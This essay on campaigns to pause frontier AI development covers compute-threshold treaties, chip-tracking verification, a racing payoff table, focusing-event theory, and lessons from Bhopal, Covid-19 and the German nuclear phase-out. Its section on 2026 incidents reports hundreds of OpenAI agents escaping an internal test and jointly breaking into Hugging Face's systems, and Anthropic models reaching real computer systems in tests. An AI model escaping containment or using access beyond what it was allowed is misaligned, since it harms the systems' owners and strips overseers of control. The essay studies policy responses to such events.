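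A 2025 draft agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence would have the United States and China lead a coalition that stops the most advanced AI development. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of any group of more than 16 leading chips or their equivalent.

### What inspectors could and could not see

An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip in the mid-2020s, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best and perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ in practice. At the practical rate, it would do about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days. Dividing the total operations in a training run by that number gives the number of chips needed to finish it in 100 days. Including cooling and other equipment, each chip uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts.

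| Training run (operations) | H100 chips needed for 100 days | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.4 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 400 megawatts |

A 400-megawatt data center uses as much electricity as a city, and satellites can observe its construction and cooling equipment. A 4-megawatt data center could pass for an ordinary factory or office complex. Satellites could therefore help enforce a limit on the largest projects, but not a limit as low as 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP.

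For smaller training runs, inspectors would have to track the chips. A few factories make nearly all advanced chips, and these factories depend on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. A treaty could require each chip to have a registered owner and location. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so the draft agreement can exempt groups of that size.

Inspectors would also need to know what the registered chips were doing, because a data centre that serves customers looks much like one that trains a model. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are working on. The developer would give inspectors a record of its training, and the inspectors would rerun short stretches of that training to see whether the fingerprints matched. They would need to check only a sample of the chips. If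 2,900 of a company's 100,000 chips were used in a forbidden run, an inspector who examined 100 at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. This works only if the fingerprints are hard to forge, and no government has tried such a system on this scale.

Hidden chips are a bigger problem. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Its middle estimate was 140,000, enough for nearly fifty simultaneous training runs of 10²⁵ operations each. If a treaty started now, its members would have to find chips like these or accept that some were unaccounted for. Inspectors could also miss stolen copies of a finished model, small experiments, and a better training method that exists only in a researcher's head.

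The ozone treaty was easier to check because cheating left traces in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after Chinese authorities acted. Even so, the cheating went on for several years before anyone noticed. A delay that the ozone layer could withstand might still defeat a pause on AI, because a hidden project could finish several generations of models in that time.

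### Would rivals keep racing?

The most common objection to a pause treaty is that China, or the United States, would sign it and keep developing AI in secret. Governments sometimes do this, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons programme. Amodei makes a version of this argument when he says that authoritarian states might build superintelligence first.

Supporters of a treaty reply that they are asking both countries to stop together, with inspections, and that neither country would win a race to build something nobody can control. The strength of this reply depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose a government values winning the race at +10, losing it at −10, a pause by both sides at 0 and a catastrophe at −100. Suppose also that the chance of catastrophe is the same whether one country races or both do, and that if both race, each is equally likely to win.

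| Chance of catastrophe | Rival's choice | Value of pausing | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Pauses | 0 | +7.8 |
| 2% | Races | −11.8 | −2 |
| 20% | Pauses | 0 | −12 |
| 20% | Races | −28 | −20 |

At 2 per cent, racing is better whatever the rival does, so a government would cheat if it could get away with it. At 20 per cent, it would rather pause if its rival does too, and would race only because it feared the rival was racing. With these values, the change comes at a chance of about 9 per cent. Inspections are useful below that level for catching governments that want to cheat, and above it mainly for reassuring governments that don't, which is an easier job.

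The values are invented, and a leader who thought losing the race meant losing the country's independence would consider losing much worse. But the example shows why arguments about China are so often about how dangerous the technology is. Two people who agree about everything Beijing is likely to do can still disagree about a treaty if one puts the risk at 2 per cent and the other at 20 per cent.

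In late 2026 Trump told the leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good", and Xi wanted more countries to have it. Campaigners for a treaty would have to change both presidents' views, or their successors', before inspectors could be of much use. They would also have to decide whether to seek a voluntary halt first. A halt like the 1958 pause in nuclear testing could begin sooner than a treaty, but without inspectors one side could use it to prepare, as the Soviet Union did before it resumed testing in 1961.

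## Preparing for accidents and keeping what was won

A serious accident could change both presidents' minds faster than any campaign. Campaigners shouldn't want one, but they can decide in advance what they would ask for after one. They would have to ask quickly, because public attention soon moves on. Once it does, governments find it easier to weaken whatever they agreed to.

### Why some accidents change laws

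In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied how Congress responded to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He described a "potential focusing event" as a sudden, fairly rare event that causes harm or raises the possibility of worse harm, and that the public learns of at about the same time as officials. He included the word "potential" because many disasters change little. Earthquakes led to more sustained work in Congress than hurricanes did, partly because engineers and seismologists had organised to ask for particular measures, while few people had done the same for hurricanes.

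John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) helps explain why advocates have to prepare before an accident. In his account, problems, proposals and politics mostly develop separately. An accident may draw attention to a problem, but specialists often need years to work out a proposal, and elections happen on a separate schedule. A policy window opens when people notice a problem, a workable proposal exists and politicians are willing to act. It usually closes soon, so an advocate who starts drafting after the accident may be too late.

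In 1972, Anthony Downs described how the public loses interest in a problem. In his issue-attention cycle, experts worry about the problem while most people ignore it, until some event alarms the public and makes people confident that the government can fix it. People then learn what a solution would cost and get discouraged or bored, and their attention moves to another issue. Downs added that the agencies and programmes created during the excitement often survive it.

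### Bhopal and Covid-19

On the night of 2 December 1984, a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate over the city. The state government confirmed about 3,800 deaths. Estimates that include later deaths reach 15,000 or more. Union Carbide also made methyl isocyanate in Institute, West Virginia, where a leak of a different chemical sent about 135 people to hospital in August 1985.

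American campaigners already had a proposal. Unions had spent years demanding that employers tell workers which chemicals they were handling, and environmental groups had joined them to demand the same for nearby residents. Philadelphia passed such a law in 1981 and New Jersey in 1983. Congress also needed to renew Superfund, the programme for cleaning up toxic waste, so supporters attached national right-to-know rules to the renewal bill. President Reagan signed it in October 1986, 22 months after Bhopal.

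The new rules made companies tell local emergency planners about dangerous chemicals and report each year how much they released. The rules did not limit releases, but reported releases fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1995, according to the EPA. Companies estimated their own figures, so actual releases may have fallen by less.

Covid-19 caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, by the World Health Organization's estimate, but it led to much less reform of pandemic prevention than that toll might suggest. In 2021 the Biden administration proposed spending about $65 billion over seven to ten years on vaccines, early warning and other preparations for the next pandemic. Congress never funded the plan on that scale. It created a White House office for pandemic preparedness, but not an independent commission like the one that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001. By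 September 2021, at least 26 states had passed laws limiting health officials' powers. The World Health Organization's members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 but postponed its most disputed part, on sharing pathogen samples and the vaccines made from them.

Specialists had plans for preventing pandemics before 2020, so having a proposal ready isn't enough. The remedy after Bhopal cost the government little and had one obvious target, the chemical industry, whereas preparing for pandemics takes money every year for an event that may not come for decades. By the time politicians could think about the next pandemic, many voters were tired of the subject and the parties had spent two years fighting over masks and closures. Scientists also disagreed about whether the virus had come from an animal or a laboratory, which made it harder to agree on what to prevent. We can't tell from two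 cases which of these differences mattered most, but the cases are evidence against the idea that a worse disaster brings better rules.

### The incidents of 2026

Before 2026, *Go Mobilize Lessons from GM Protests for Pausing AI* called it a key uncertainty whether AI would have trigger events like those that turned Europeans against GM crops. In 2026, several came within two months. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped an internal test and worked together to break into Hugging Face's systems. About a week after OpenAI announced this, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had got into real computer systems during tests, according to AP's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that people building AI believed "it could kill us all by the end of the decade", and his posts reached more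 than 100 million people overnight.

The July break-in fits Birkland's definition even though it did little lasting damage, because it suggested that something worse could happen. Coxon's resignation revealed an insider's opinion rather than a new accident. He was a credible witness partly because he had given up money to speak. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up* reports that he left after four months, two months before he would have received any company shares. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners. Campaigners who say he exposed a cover-up are therefore getting the story wrong.

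PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face break-in. In the week of Coxon's resignation they reached 681, nearly fourteen times the rate before July. The numbers come from a Guardian report, whose text appears on Formosa Deportiva, and srednja.hr's *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji* also credits them to the Guardian. PauseAI also held protests in Paris, London and Berlin in the week of the resignation, and Coxon was speaking to people who had already heard about the break-in, so the numbers don't show that a worried person recruits better than a technical failure. One new member of Pull the Plug named both the break-in and the resignation as her reasons for joining.

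The Guardian put the increase over August and September at about fourfold, which suggests that the peak was brief. PauseAI has not published figures on how many of the new volunteers stayed. If 30 per cent of an ordinary week's 50 recruits were still active after six months, but only 5 per cent of the surge week's 681 were, the ordinary week would have added 15 lasting volunteers and the surge week 34. The surge week would then have added about twice as many lasting volunteers as an ordinary week, from about fourteen times as many recruits.

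### Three weeks in September

Members of Congress began responding within days of OpenAI's announcement. On 23 July Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to make developers keep a way of shutting down their systems. The bill would also let the government order a shutdown (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In August Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman, pushed to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

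Coxon's posts caused a much bigger rush. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* describes calls the next day for a special session of Congress and a new federal agency. Senator Josh Hawley told OpenAI that his subcommittee was investigating the break-in. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. According to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, people involved in the talks said the resignation was the bill's main motivation.

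By the next day, the senators were disagreeing about how far to go (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). Under one version, the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable care and send in government auditors, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). But President Trump suggested that existing powers were enough. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that he called the idea of AI destroying the world a "hoax". It also reports that the House had only one more week in session before the November elections.

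On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that Congress had essentially lost its chance to act on AI safety before the elections. On 29 September, three weeks after the resignation, they reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the negotiations had stalled. Trump and six companies signed their voluntary accord the same day.

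The incidents quickly led to bills, investigations and a voluntary accord, but to no federal law. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that members of Congress still did not agree on the main ideas for such a law. Coxon should not get too much credit for the bills, because Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced their plan to ban superintelligence five days before he resigned.

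In Kingdon's terms, people had noticed the problem, but politicians were not ready to act, and there were too many proposals. In November, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) listed about a dozen proposals on frontier safety and hacking by AI agents. One of the most developed, the FRONTIER Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's work in an emergency, but its supporters had not settled whether it should override state laws.

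After Bhopal, the right-to-know campaign also had the advantage of a larger bill that Congress needed to pass. Supporters of tighter chip export controls found a similar opportunity in November 2026, after newspapers revealed in late October that Nvidia's chief executive had a close relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. They already had several bills and, Lau and colleagues report, tried to attach parts of them to the annual defence bill, with support from the House leaders of both parties.

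Opponents can also use a window of political opportunity. The Senate draft that Reuters described would have stopped states from enforcing some of their own AI laws. A campaign that wanted any federal law before the elections might have accepted this and ended up with weaker protections than before. Campaigners should therefore decide before an accident both what they want and what they will refuse to trade for it.

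Some preparation for the next incident has begun. The new House caucus on AI safety plans to call on its members' contacts in industry and intelligence to work out what happened and advise Congress. A group called Irreplaceable, modelled on the nuclear freeze campaign, has started a campaign costing at least $1 million for a halt to all frontier AI development. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, expects future incidents to make people suddenly more worried about AI. If it is right, campaigners will need draft amendments, experts who can check the facts within a day, and someone to call each new volunteer that week.

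### How gains wear away

Downs was right that institutions can outlast public excitement, but they may be weakened. In 2006 the EPA let more companies report toxic releases on a short form that left out the details neighbours wanted. Twelve states sued, and Congress restored the old rule in 2009. By then the reports had regular users, including state officials and local groups, who noticed when information disappeared.

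The EU has delayed part of its AI Act. Duties for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them to December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI built into products such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The technical standards that companies needed were late, which gave officials a practical reason for the delay. The amendment also added bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material, and it did not postpone the separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models, which had begun in August 2025. The Act remains law, but companies have up to 16 more months to ask for further changes.

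A rule can also take effect on time and change very little. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish bias audits. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for a 2024 study and found audits from 18. They couldn't tell how many of the other 373 were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers their software. The city reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state comptroller's auditors later reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible problems.

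| Sign that a gain is slipping | What to check | What can protect it |
|---|---|---|
| Officials postpone duties | Whether guidance and standards are on schedule | Basic duties that begin even if the guidance is late |
| Few companies face penalties | Inspections carried out, not just complaints received | A right for outsiders to sue, and published inspection results |
| The regulator loses staff | Vacancies and budget for each task | Funding for several years, or fees from industry |
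| Exemptions grow | How many developers the rule still covers | A public vote in the legislature on any change |
| The public moves on | Polls that don't prompt people, and lapsed memberships | A permanent group paid to watch the regulator |

Each device has a drawback. For example, fees protect a regulator from budget cuts but may make it reluctant to close down the companies that pay them. A duty that begins before the guidance is ready may be unfair to small firms that can't afford lawyers.

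Public attention is the hardest gain to keep, as the freeze campaign found in the mid-1980s. AP reports that 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, but the poll was taken in September, the month of Coxon's warning. Asking the same question in a month with little AI news would better test whether the concern has lasted.

### When winning does harm

A campaign can also keep its gains and still make people worse off. Opponents of nuclear power won many of their fights after a reactor's core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Most studies found that the accident had no measurable effect on health, but it showed that a serious failure was possible. That September, nearly 200,000 people rallied against nuclear power in New York.

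American utilities were already cancelling reactors before the accident, because construction costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. Stricter safety rules afterwards raised costs further. In 1985 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, shut two nuclear plants over safety concerns. The economist Edson Severnini found in 2017 that coal plants had replaced almost all of the lost electricity. In the areas where coal burning rose most, average birth weight fell by about 134 grams. Regulators and managers closed those plants, not protesters, but the study shows that closing a nuclear plant can harm health when coal replaces it.

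The movement was more influential in Germany. In 1975 farmers, wine-growers and students occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, and the authorities eventually abandoned the project. The Greens, whose roots were partly in such protests, entered the national government in 1998, and a law of 2002 set out a gradual end to nuclear power. Chancellor Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010. Within months of the Fukushima disaster in Japan in March 2011, however, Germany had closed eight of its 17 reactors and set a deadline of 2022 for the rest. The last three closed in April 2023. Fukushima had opened a policy window, and Germany already had a plan from the 2002 law.

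The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated what the closures after Fukushima cost. They used hourly data from power plants to predict how each would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports made up most of the difference. In their 2019 working paper, they put the extra deaths from air pollution at about 1,100 a year and the total cost at about $12 billion a year. The version published in 2022 lowered the cost estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion, still mostly from deaths. They concluded that the benefits of avoiding accidents and nuclear waste were much smaller than the costs, unless officials greatly overestimated the risk.

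Supporters of the phase-out point out that Germany burned about half as much coal for electricity in 2023 as in 2010, while renewables grew from about a sixth of its electricity to more than half. They argue that the movement against nuclear power also built political support for wind and solar. This is probably true, but it doesn't answer the economists. They compared Germany with how it would have been with more reactors, not with how it was in 2010, and coal use could have fallen faster with those reactors.

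Other objections are stronger. The death toll depends on how much harm small amounts of pollution do, which is uncertain. Governments also chose which plants to close and could have closed coal plants first. And no one can confidently estimate the chance of a rare nuclear disaster from a handful of accidents. But counting only deaths, if a disaster would kill 10,000 people, the closures would have to lower its yearly probability by 11 percentage points to balance 1,100 pollution deaths a year. If it would kill 100,000, they would have to lower it by 1.1 points. Both figures are far higher than most estimates of the risk from German reactors.

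AI campaigners can reply that the risk of extinction changes this calculation. Suppose a pause caused a million deaths a year by delaying new medicines. With eight billion people alive, it would still save lives on average if each year of pause lowered the chance of extinction by more than one in 8,000. But nobody can measure a change that small, and the same reasoning could justify almost any harm. A campaign that relies on this reasoning has no obvious point at which to admit that its demand is doing harm, unless it chooses one in advance.

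### Deciding in advance what would change a demand

Opponents of nuclear power could have asked for each reactor to close only once renewable power or lower consumption could cover its output, and for closures to stop if coal burning rose. This would have closed reactors more slowly and been harder to fit into a slogan, but it would have made opponents monitor coal plants as well as reactors.

For a national pause on AI, the closest equivalent to coal is development in other countries. Before winning, a campaign could announce that it would reconsider if foreign developers closed half the gap with the paused companies within a year. If they did, it could demand export controls or a treaty instead of a longer pause at home. The campaign could also track whether safety researchers were making progress without newer models to study. If they weren't, it might ask for an exemption that let them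 train new ones under supervision.

A campaign also has to decide what would persuade it that development could resume. The Statement on Superintelligence makes scientific agreement one of its conditions but doesn't specify which scientists count or how many must agree. A clearer version might name a panel, a set of tests and a date for the first review. It could also list results that would justify stricter limits, such as a model hiding its abilities from inspectors.

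Companies could exploit a published rule, for example by moving work abroad to trigger it. Measuring progress worldwide, rather than at one company's offices, would make this harder. The rule could reduce the sense of betrayal that Leicht expects when a movement drops its demand, because members would have known the conditions when they joined. People who don't depend on the campaign for a salary should do the measuring, because an organisation that has spent ten years raising money for a pause would have a strong incentive to find that the pause was working.
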